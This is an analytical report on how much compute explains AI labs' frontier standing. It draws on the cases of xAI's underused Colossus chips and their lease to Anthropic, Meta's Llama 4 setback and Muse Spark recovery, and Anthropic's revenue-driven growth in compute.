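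The regression suggests that a training run with 2.8 times the compute, the ratio between OpenAI's and xAI's chip stocks, would gain about 0.35 log-odds, enough to raise a score of 50% to 59%. The gap between an efficient and an inefficient model from the same lab is more than three times as large. If two labs are equally skilled and the residuals follow a normal distribution with the spread the study found, a lab with 2.8 times the other's compute would have the better model about 69% of the time, and a lab with ten times the compute about 87% of the time. Flagship models probably vary less than the full range of a lab's models, so the lab with more compute may have somewhat better odds than these.

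These odds are consistent with the changing order of the five labs and give little support to the claim that compute determines the ranking among labs that all have a lot of it.

The study is much better evidence that a lab cannot stand still. Imagine a developer that kept training with Llama 2's compute and improved only as fast as the field as a whole. By the last period its score would have risen from 30% to about 46%, while GPT-4.5 reached 85%. This supports the view of Mertens and colleagues that developers without growing access to compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier. (Below the frontier they found the opposite trend, with the compute needed for a modest fixed score falling at least 50-fold.)

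The regression may also understate how much chips help a lab, because *c* measures only the compute used to train the released model. If a lab uses thousands of chips to find a better training method, the benefit appears in its developer effect or in the residuals. Part of the "secret sauce" may therefore come from compute used for experiments. For example, Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute had grown from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

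### Later evidence and reasoning models

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, also found that scores rise with compute. In Epoch AI's data, each tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP came with a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The gain on MATH Level 5 was about 17 points, but scores varied much more around the trend.

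Epoch AI inferred the training compute of several closed models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Any plot of benchmark scores against these estimates is partly circular, because the method already assumes that scores and compute are related.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence to March 2026. It combines about 5,000 existing test results with more than 2,000 new ones, including results for OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS. For each level of pre-training compute, it estimates the score that only the best 2% of models exceed, rather than the average score. For models with 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, that score is about 56% on MMLU-Pro and 42% on GPQA.

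On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a ceiling fitted to one period's models also held for the next period's, with coverage errors within two percentage points. On MATH Level 5 the ceiling kept rising, mainly among models trained with a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues also found that, in the latest data, the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, was 94% on MATH Level 5 but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. This suggests that size matters more for knowledge than for mathematics, and MMLU-Pro, the main benchmark of Mertens and colleagues, mostly tests knowledge. It does not compare low-compute models with high-compute ones, however, because a small model can still use considerable compute if it trains on enough text.

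The wide spread between models from the same lab also fits the idea that compute sets a ceiling on performance. Zhang and colleagues found that models straight out of pre-training often score worse than others trained with less compute, but the best scores after post-training rise consistently with compute. More compute raises the score a lab could reach, and how close the lab gets depends on its later choices.

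No comparable breakdown exists for the reasoning models that now lead the field. When Mertens and colleagues added the 10 reasoning models they had excluded, compute remained the largest contributor to progress at the frontier, but by a smaller margin. They expect that the analysis can be properly extended once data on inference compute are available. The extension would also have to count post-training. According to a post by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers have since come to rely heavily on other methods, such as distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

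Comparisons between models also depend on how much compute each model uses to answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared several generations of models at different token budgets. Later models usually did better at large budgets, mainly because they could solve more problems and did so more reliably, with little reduction in the number of tokens they needed. The benefit of a larger budget varied widely between benchmarks, and may be greatest where a model can search for answers, revise its work or check it with tools. A test with a fixed budget can therefore understate a newer model's lead on such tasks, and in a regression on training compute, the lower score would look like inefficiency.

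## How far did xAI's chips take it?

xAI reached the frontier within about two years of its founding, largely because it could build data centres so quickly, but its chips did not keep it there. Elon Musk started the company in 2023, and in July 2025 Artificial Analysis ranked its model Grok 4 first in the world. By September 2026 Grok was far behind the leader, although xAI's stock of chips had tripled in 2025 and was still growing. Unlike Microsoft and Amazon, xAI bought its chips mainly to build its own models, so its history is a fairer test of whether compute is sufficient.

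### Two years to the frontier

xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, took only 122 days to build, as the blogger Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, notes. The building had been a factory for home appliances. The Information reported that the speed of the project caused anxiety at OpenAI and other rivals, and that employees of a competing data-centre company flew over the site to photograph it. In March 2025 xAI bought a Memphis warehouse for a second site, Colossus 2, which had 200 megawatts of capacity six months later, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

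xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. It was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch's estimate is about 4.6 × 10²⁶, more than four times its figure for any earlier model, though it has no estimate for some closed models. Grok 3 went straight to the top of Arena's ranking by user votes. xAI had caught up, but apparently with a much larger training run than its rivals had used.

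Grok 4 followed in July 2025, trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Artificial Analysis scored it at 73 on the version of its index then in use, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both scored 70. However, Grok 4 did not set a record on the ECI. Four weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 2.6 points higher. GPT-5 probably used no more training compute than Grok 4, since it seems to have used less than GPT-4.5.

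### Falling behind with more chips

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and put SpaceX executive Michael Nicolls in charge. That spring he told staff that xAI was "clearly behind" its competitors, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. Musk said publicly that Grok was behind in coding. In September Grok 4.7 scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

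The chips kept coming, if more slowly than Musk had promised. Early in 2026 he announced that Colossus 2 had passed one gigawatt and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, as 24.KG's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений* reported. In September Epoch AI put the whole Memphis campus, including Colossus 1, at 1.29 gigawatts and 670,000 chips, according to Heffernan (2026), in *Musk and Colossus*. (Epoch's figure leaves out cooling, so the campus's total power draw was higher.)

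### What 11% utilisation does to a stock of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. For a training run, it is the arithmetic the model requires, about 6*ND*, divided by the arithmetic the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. In the spring of 2026, xAI's utilisation was about 11%.

The 11% figure comes from an internal xAI memo. Business Insider first reported on the memo, and The Information then published the figure, citing a person who had seen the data. The figure described xAI's rate "in recent weeks", when the company had around 500,000 Nvidia chips. A researcher at a rival lab called 11% appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors had trouble exceeding 40%. The often-quoted 40% is therefore closer to a good result than to an average.

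The comparison changed as the story spread. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* compared xAI's rate with 43% at Meta and 46% at Google. Those figures may well come from single training runs, since Meta had published the same percentage for Llama 3 in 2024 and Google for PaLM in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* applied the 11% to Colossus 1 alone, citing a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities.

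To find how many chips would do the same work at 40%, one multiplies the stock by 11/40, or 0.275:

| Source | Chips said to run at 11% | Chips that would do the same work at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | about 500,000 | about 138,000 |
| Wccftech | 550,000 | about 151,000 |
| Tom's Hardware (Colossus 1 only) | 220,000 | about 61,000 |

Low utilisation has just as large an effect on a single training run. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 200,000 H100s would take 72 days at 40% utilisation and 263 days at 11%. The training compute estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 may also be too high if they assumed normal utilisation.

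Low utilisation could also change how xAI compares with other labs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 2.8 times as many H100-equivalents as xAI. If OpenAI ran its chips at 40% utilisation and xAI at 11%, OpenAI would get about ten times as much useful work from them, and xAI would be close to counting as a compute-poor lab. But nobody outside OpenAI knows its average utilisation, and 11% may not describe xAI's whole year.

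### Idle chips, mixed chips and distance

xAI's 11% rate could reflect idle chips rather than slow training runs. Chips sit idle between runs while researchers study the results and decide what to try next. If every run reached 40% but the chips were busy only 27.5% of the time, the average across all the chips would be 11%. Published figures for single runs leave out this idle time, so comparing them with xAI's average makes xAI look worse than it was.

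Some evidence suggests that idle time was a large part of the problem. Colossus ran at less than half of its capacity in 2025, according to a New York Times report summarised in *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026). If half the chips were still idle when Nicolls wrote his memo, the other half must have averaged 22%, which is also poor.

Tom's Hardware blames the mixture of chips in Colossus 1, which had roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s. In a large training run, each chip computes its share of a step, then exchanges results with the others before the next step begins. If the shares are equal, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones.

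This can explain only a little of the shortfall at Colossus 1. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast, so the site had the peak speed of 250,000 H100s. If every chip ran at H100 speed, the site would do the work of 220,000 H100s, a loss of 12%, which would lower utilisation from 40% to about 35%.

Joining Colossus 1 to newer sites would waste more computing power, because many more fast chips would have to wait for slower ones. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that SpaceX tried to connect Colossus 1 to two campuses more than ten miles away and had trouble with network delays, ageing network equipment and the mixture of chips. If all 500,000 chips had worked on one training run at H100 speed, and the 280,000 outside Colossus 1 were GB200s, utilisation would have fallen from 40% to 21%, still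 nearly twice the reported rate. The rest of the shortfall must have had other causes, such as idle time, network delays or immature software.

A lab can train a model across several distant sites, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023, but this requires networks and software that xAI apparently did not have at Colossus 1. By May 2026 xAI had moved its main training work to Colossus 2, where all the chips are from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, according to the Mirae Asset report. That should have ended the problem of mixed chips, but four months later Grok 4.7 was still 12 points behind the leader. Four months may be too short for better hardware to improve a released model.

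### Renting the chips to rivals

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed on 6 May 2026 to rent more than 300 megawatts of capacity at Colossus 1. The lease covered the whole site, with over 220,000 chips, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Anthropic was short of chips to serve its customers and planned to use these mainly for inference. Old network equipment and mixed generations of chips are much less of a problem for inference than for training, because a small group of chips can answer a query without waiting for the rest of the data centre. So the site was worth more to Anthropic than to a lab that wanted it for one enormous training run.

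However, SpaceX disclosed in its stock-market prospectus two weeks later, quoted in Willison (2026), that the Anthropic agreements covered capacity at Colossus 2, where it was training Grok 5, as well as at Colossus 1, the site its engineers had struggled with. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts at nearly $45 billion in all. Google's contract for 110,000 chips followed in June.

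Anthropic has since rented much more. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* reports that Anthropic's commitment will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic said in its November prospectus it expects in December 2026. Google's contract works out at about $8,400 per chip per month. At that price, Anthropic's extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 220,000 more chips.

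Together, the leases would then cover about 550,000 of the 670,000 chips that Epoch AI counted in Memphis in September, leaving about 120,000 for Grok. This estimate is rough, because SpaceX is still adding chips and Anthropic may be paying a different price. But it suggests that by the end of 2026 xAI could be training on a small part of its owner's chips, in which case any shortage for Grok would be partly SpaceX's choice.

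Musk's messages to staff are further evidence of this. The New York Times reported on 23 November that in August he had temporarily renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*. He threatened to dismiss anyone who wasted chips while the company could not compete. He also asked for weekly reports justifying chip use and told engineers that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores, according to Takvim's *Elon Musk mühendislere patladı*.

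The leases show that Anthropic and Google could earn more from these chips than SpaceX could with Grok, or at least expected to. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, told The New York Times that renting out capacity brought SpaceX substantially more money than Grok did. But a lab's revenue depends on how many customers it has, not just on how well its researchers use the chips. SpaceX and its customers may also have had other motives. Alderson points out that SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, that Google already owned a large stake in it, and that Musk was fighting OpenAI in court and might have wanted to help one of its competitors.

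### Was xAI short of chips, or bad at using them?

xAI's decline arguably fits the view that compute determines which labs stay at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had the least total compute of the five leading American labs at the end of 2025, even though Colossus was an exceptionally large single site. OpenAI's compute had more than quadrupled that year, while xAI's had tripled. By these estimates, xAI was losing ground in compute before it lost ground in models. The estimates contradict the blogger clo2xuewuliu's claim, in *Compute Is Not Intelligence*, that xAI failed despite the largest compute advantage in the history of AI.

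But xAI was using less than half of Colossus's capacity, which suggests that a shortage of chips was not its main problem. OpenAI used about half of its stock, or 870,000 H100-equivalents, for research and training. xAI had far fewer customers to serve and could in principle have used nearly all of its 620,000 for research, which would have cut OpenAI's advantage from 2.8-fold to about 1.4-fold.

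Compute explains the labs' ranking better if one counts only the useful work the chips did. By that measure, xAI may have had a tenth of OpenAI's compute. But the measure also reflects much of a lab's skill, because keeping chips busy takes good engineers and steady research plans. So if compute measured this way determines the ranking, engineering and management partly determine it too.

Staff departures probably made things worse. Fortune (2026) reported that nine of Musk's eleven co-founders and about a dozen senior engineers had left by mid-March 2026. The company paused Macrohard, its project to build an AI agent for office work, when the project's leader left within weeks of his appointment. But the departures cannot be the whole explanation, because four of the nine co-founders left only in February and March 2026, after the year in which so much of Colossus stood idle. Some people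 may also have left because xAI was already falling behind.

Data may have been another weakness. Staff worried that poor training data had left Grok far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Futurism's *Back to One*. More chips would not have fixed the data directly, although a lab can use chips to generate and test training data.

Weak demand explains why xAI leased out its chips better than it explains the performance of its models. Downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January 2026 to about 8.3 million in April, and daily users fell from 13.9 million to 12.2 million, according to Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*. A controversy over sexualised images had inflated the January downloads. xAI had spare chips to rent out because it had fewer customers than it had planned for. But it could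 also have used those chips for research, so the lack of customers should have helped its models in the short run.

The evidence suggests that xAI's chips helped it reach the frontier quickly but were not enough to keep it there. Chips were not the only reason it got there, since its co-founders had come from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft Research. We cannot tell from one company's history how much of its later decline was due to departures, data or management. But xAI's case does show that a lab can own hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and still lack what it needs to build a leading model with them.

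SpaceX is still developing Grok. It moved engineers from other projects to Grok's core abilities, and in November it laid off about 60 people who worked on its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. That month it also announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas. S&P Global (2026) reported in August that SpaceX's managers were aiming for up to 20 gigawatts of AI capacity by the end of 2027 but considered about 15 more realistic. Even 15 gigawatts would be more than eleven times the capacity of the Memphis campus in September. However, Grok may not get most of it. Musk said on 18 November that Anthropic wanted far more capacity, and mentioned a possible 10 gigawatts.

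## Why did Meta fall behind in 2025 despite its chips?

Meta fell behind because it did not use its chips to produce a competitive model. It never released the model from its largest training run, and it had no reasoning model when its rivals did. It is less clear why the large run failed, since most accounts rely on unnamed sources. In 2026 Meta got close to the frontier again with new staff, new training methods and probably more chips for its AI lab.

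### Small runs for a company with so many chips

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, to process each token. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent digest of Meta's published figures, gives the sizes and token counts below. Training compute is calculated as 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

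| Model | Parameters, active / total | Training tokens | Training compute | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion / 109 billion | about 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | yes |
| Maverick | 17 billion / 400 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | yes |
| Behemoth | 288 billion / nearly 2 trillion | over 30 trillion | about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | no |

The figure for Behemoth assumes that Meta trained it on the full mixture of 30 trillion tokens.

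Pre-training Scout and Maverick together took 7.38 million H100-hours. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Meta's AI lab had more than 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, enough to do both runs in less than two days. Behemoth trained on 32,000 chips, less than a sixth of that stock. At the speed Meta reported, 390 trillion operations per second per chip, the run would take about seven weeks. That speed is about 40% of an H100's usual peak, but only about 20% of its peak in the 8-bit number format Meta used.

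Maverick's training run was also much smaller than that of Meta's previous flagship. Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16 times as much as Maverick. xAI's Grok 3, released two months before Maverick, used about 200 times as much by Epoch's estimate. (Maverick also learned from Behemoth's outputs during training, so it benefited from some compute that its own total leaves out.)

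A low score for Maverick is therefore roughly what scaling laws would predict. But Meta had enough chips for a much larger training run, and had started one.

### What Meta claimed and what others measured

Meta claimed in its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks. It also claimed that Maverick matched DeepSeek's V3 in reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters. Maverick's ECI score of 132.7, compared with 133.1 for V3, roughly supports the comparison with DeepSeek.

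When Meta released Maverick, better models than V3 were already out. DeepSeek had followed V3 with R1, and Maverick was nearly 10 points behind OpenAI's o1, which was four months older. Meta released nothing better that year, so by the end of 2025 it was 21 points behind the leader. With progress of 15 points a year, that gap is about 17 months.

Scout did worse than Maverick even though it used almost twice as much training compute. In Meta's own tests, Scout scored 57.2% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, while Maverick scored 69.8%. Maverick has nearly four times as many total parameters, a difference not reflected in the 6*ND* estimate of training compute. Meta also says that using Behemoth as a teacher model substantially improved Maverick.

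Meta also advertised a score of 1417 on Arena (then called LMArena), which ranks models by user votes. The score came from an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, as Meta's announcement stated, but many readers took it as evidence about the version released for download. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had tuned the experimental version to voters' preferences. The released version ranked far lower when they tested it. The dispute damaged trust in Meta's results, but it does not explain why the released model was weak.

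### Which explanations have documents behind them

The best-documented explanation is that Meta had no reasoning model. If reasoning training had improved Maverick as much as DeepSeek improved from V3 to R1, Maverick would have reached an ECI of about 139, closing a little under half of its gap to xAI's Grok 4. So Meta needed more than reasoning training to catch up.

Meta's announcement also shows that its engineers had difficulty with post-training. They found that fine-tuning on example answers could restrict a model's exploration too much during reinforcement learning, which hurt its reasoning, coding and mathematics. They removed more than half of Maverick's fine-tuning examples as too easy, and 95% of Behemoth's. They also had to rebuild their reinforcement-learning software for a model of Behemoth's size. Meta said it had solved these problems and claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5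 on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Outsiders could not check these claims because Meta never released Behemoth.

We have only second-hand accounts of why Meta dropped Behemoth. The engineer Lockwood writes in his public notes that Meta dropped the model because it performed poorly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions reports that Meta had discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model, which would make the decision partly commercial. Poor performance seems the likelier main reason, since Meta badly needed a strong model at the time.

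Little evidence suggests that Llama 4's architecture was at fault. Llama 4 was Meta's first mixture-of-experts family, and its Scout model used a new attention design to handle very long texts. But DeepSeek's earlier V3 was also a mixture of experts and performed well, so the general approach was sound. Meta may have executed it badly or changed too many things at once, but its published documents do not show this.

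It is similarly unclear whether pre-training data held Meta back. Meta disclosed that it used public, licensed and in-house data, including public Facebook and Instagram posts, but the disclosure doesn't show that the data were poor. A year later, Meta listed better data curation among the improvements in its new models, which suggests that the earlier data could have been better curated.

Accounts of organisational trouble at Meta rely mostly on unnamed sources. Blaze Media's *The price tag on Mark Zuckerberg's bid for 'superintelligence'*, an opinion piece, cites reports that Meta reorganised its AI division four times in six months. Much of this reorganisation came after Llama 4, so it cannot have caused that model's problems, but it may help explain why Meta took a year to release a successor.

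### A new lab and a new series of models

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by rebuilding the whole AI organisation. In mid-2025 he created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research for 12 years, left during the overhaul, as AFP reported in *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026).

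Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the deal as a way to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and his best staff. According to the analysis, Meta offered top researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes more than $1 billion. By mid-August 2025 it had hired more than 50 researchers from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, according to Blaze Media. In October Meta cut 600 jobs from its new superintelligence lab but spared TBD Lab, the small group that Wang led.

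The first result was Muse Spark, a reasoning model that Meta released on 8 April 2026 without open weights. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it a score of 52, compared with 18 for Maverick and 13 for Scout. Only one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Muse Spark was weaker at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools. Kan and colleagues were less impressed because it trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, both open-weight models, on most benchmarks.

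Meta then released three updates in quick succession. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis's posts on *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The October scores come from Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. The index changed during these months, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Date in 2026 | Meta's best model | Leading model | Gap |
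|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Muse Spark 1.1, 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2, 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | 7 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3, 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 4 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full, 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 2 |

In September Meta was also one point ahead of OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra the next day. On version 4.3 of the index, Astra scores 53 and Muse Spark 1.3 scores 48, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Muse Spark 1.3*. Meta's 62 also came from a setting that only its partners could use, while the version on general sale scored 61. Even so, Meta had gone from 17 months behind to within a few points of the leader. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had put Meta at least five points behind again.

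### Did Muse Spark need a tenth of the compute?

In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta claims that its new pre-training recipe can match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta says its researchers trained a series of small models with the recipe, fitted a scaling law to the results, and compared the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The claim is about the recipe's efficiency, not how much compute Muse Spark itself used.

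Some press coverage confused the two. VentureBeat reported that Muse Spark achieved its reasoning abilities with less than a tenth of Maverick's compute, and attributed this to "thought compression". But Meta uses that term for a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model learns to solve problems with fewer tokens. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta has not published Muse Spark's training compute or parameter count. The model may well have used more compute than Maverick.

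If Meta's claim of a tenfold gain is right, about half of that gain, measured in doublings, could have come from catching up with what the whole field had learned. The shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured up to early 2025 works out at three- to fourfold a year. If that pace continued, Meta's recipe gained about another threefold. The new researchers, who came largely from the leading labs, could have brought some of that knowledge with them. However, Meta inferred the tenfold figure from small models, and nobody outside the company has checked it.

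### Better methods, more chips, or both?

Meta had a very large stock of chips throughout, so changes in staff, methods and data appear to explain much of its recovery. But Epoch AI thinks the AI lab's share of those chips has probably grown too. In mid-2025 Meta split its compute about equally between AI models and recommender systems, and Zuckerberg then promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute".

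By Epoch's median estimates, the total compute of Meta's lab grew at least two-and-a-half-fold in 2025, while OpenAI's more than quadrupled. Meta's lab therefore had many more chips for Muse Spark than for Llama 4, but it had not clearly gained on OpenAI. Unless these rough estimates are badly wrong, a larger share of the industry's compute is unlikely to explain most of Meta's jump in April 2026.

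Additional chips may explain more of Meta's later progress. Kan and colleagues projected in July that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, although part of it would go to recommendations and advertising. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, its new gigawatt-scale site. Zuckerberg credited both a large amount of compute and rigorous scientific work, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*.

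Meta was also producing much more training data by then. In late May 2026 it assigned about 3,000 engineers to work full-time on creating reinforcement learning tasks, and it had already begun recording employees' screens for examples of real office work. Muse Spark's biggest gains that summer were in agentic work, which such tasks are meant to teach. On one test of banking support, its score rose from 35% to 47% between August and September. The timing is consistent with the new data having helped, but Meta changed so much at once that the contributions of data, researchers and chips cannot be separated.

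Llama 4 is strong evidence against the claim that compute is sufficient to stay at the frontier. In early 2025 Meta's AI lab probably had more chips than Anthropic's, yet it ended the year far behind. This counts against the claim even if Maverick was weak because Meta trained it with so little compute, since the claim is about labs that have enough chips, and Meta's lab had them. Meta also tried to use those chips to train Behemoth, but still had no frontier model to release.

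A weaker claim still holds: a company with many chips and a lot of money can recover from a failure that would finish a smaller lab. Meta had the money to replace its research leadership, rebuild for a year and plan up to $145 billion of spending for 2026. Google's return to the top in late October also fits this claim, but xAI has not yet recovered.

Meta's AI lab had hundreds of thousands of chips even at its lowest point, so Meta's history does not show that a lab can reach the frontier with few chips.

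## Do chips make labs strong, or do strong labs get the chips?

Chips do make labs stronger, but the effect looks larger than it is because strong labs can also buy more chips. A lab with a good model earns revenue and attracts investors, then spends much of the money on chips. Labs with more chips would therefore tend to have better models even if the chips added nothing to quality, which economists call reverse causation. Anthropic, the clearest case, took the lead in 2026 with less compute than OpenAI, and its success has since paid for much more.

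### How much correlation the wrong direction can produce

Let *q* be the quality of a lab's models and *c* the logarithm of its compute:

$$q = \alpha c + u, \qquad c = \beta q + v$$

Here α is the effect of compute on model quality, and β is the effect of model quality on compute. The term *u* covers everything else that makes models good, such as skilled researchers, and *v* covers everything else that helps a lab get chips, such as a rich parent company.

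Suppose that compute has no effect on quality (α = 0), that β is 1, and that *u* and *v* are independent and have the same variance across labs. Then *q* = *u* and *c* = *u* + *v*, so the correlation between quality and compute is 1/√2, or about 0.7. The rank correlation among the five leading American labs at the end of 2025 was 0.8, and a figure of roughly that size could arise even if compute did not affect quality.

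We know from the scaling experiments of 2020 and 2022 that α is not 0. The researchers chose how much compute each model got, so a model's good results could not have caused it to get more compute. Reverse causation is a problem when comparing whole labs, because a lab's stock of chips partly reflects how well its earlier models did.

### Anthropic's path to the lead

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the ECI record from GPT-4 in March 2024, and its Claude Fable 5 took it from GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026. The two models were funded differently. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was only $41 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure that year at $433 million. Investors must have paid for most of the chips used for Claude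 3 Opus. They were probably backing the team as much as any product, since Anthropic's founders had been research executives at OpenAI.

Anthropic still had less compute than OpenAI when it approached its second record. Its cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, and its capacity at the end of 2025 was about 70% of OpenAI's, according to an OpenAI memo. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion over the whole year. Even if only a third of that fell in the first half, OpenAI would have spent nearly twice as much as Anthropic in the months when Anthropic took the lead.

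Spending is an imperfect measure of compute because many of Anthropic's chips are cheaper. But Anthropic was not ahead of OpenAI in compute before June by any of these measures, so a larger stock of chips cannot explain why its model was better.

Anthropic has been closing its compute gap with OpenAI. Its compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, by You's estimate. Some outside forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If they are right, someone who looked only at the December figures would see a leading lab with as many chips as anyone, and might wrongly conclude that it had the chips before it became a leader.

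### From a good model to more chips

The loop starts when a lab releases a better model and customers use it more. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it needs continuous releases to stay competitive.

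Revenue then attracts investment. In March 2025, when Anthropic was earning about $1 billion a year, it raised $3.5 billion, partly to expand its compute, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round*. By June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion in all.

The lab uses that money to sign contracts for chips. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, according to calculations from its October prospectus in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The chips arrive over the following months and years, and the lab uses some of them to develop its next model.

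A good model also helps a lab earn more from the chips it already has. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company credits better models for some of this increase, but the figure would also rise if customers started using capacity that Anthropic had already bought.

The table shows revenue gradually replacing investors as the main source of money for compute. The third-quarter revenue figure comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which describes November's revised prospectus.

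| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.43 billion | $10.60 |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $1.60 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | nearly $0.60 |

A lab's revenue depends only partly on the quality of its model. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's position largely to its early focus on business customers. A lab with an equally good model but mostly free users would earn less and could buy fewer chips.

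### When demand outran the chips

Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April 2026. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but was on course for 80-fold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. To grow 80-fold, revenue would have to keep tripling every quarter, which Amodei hoped would not happen.

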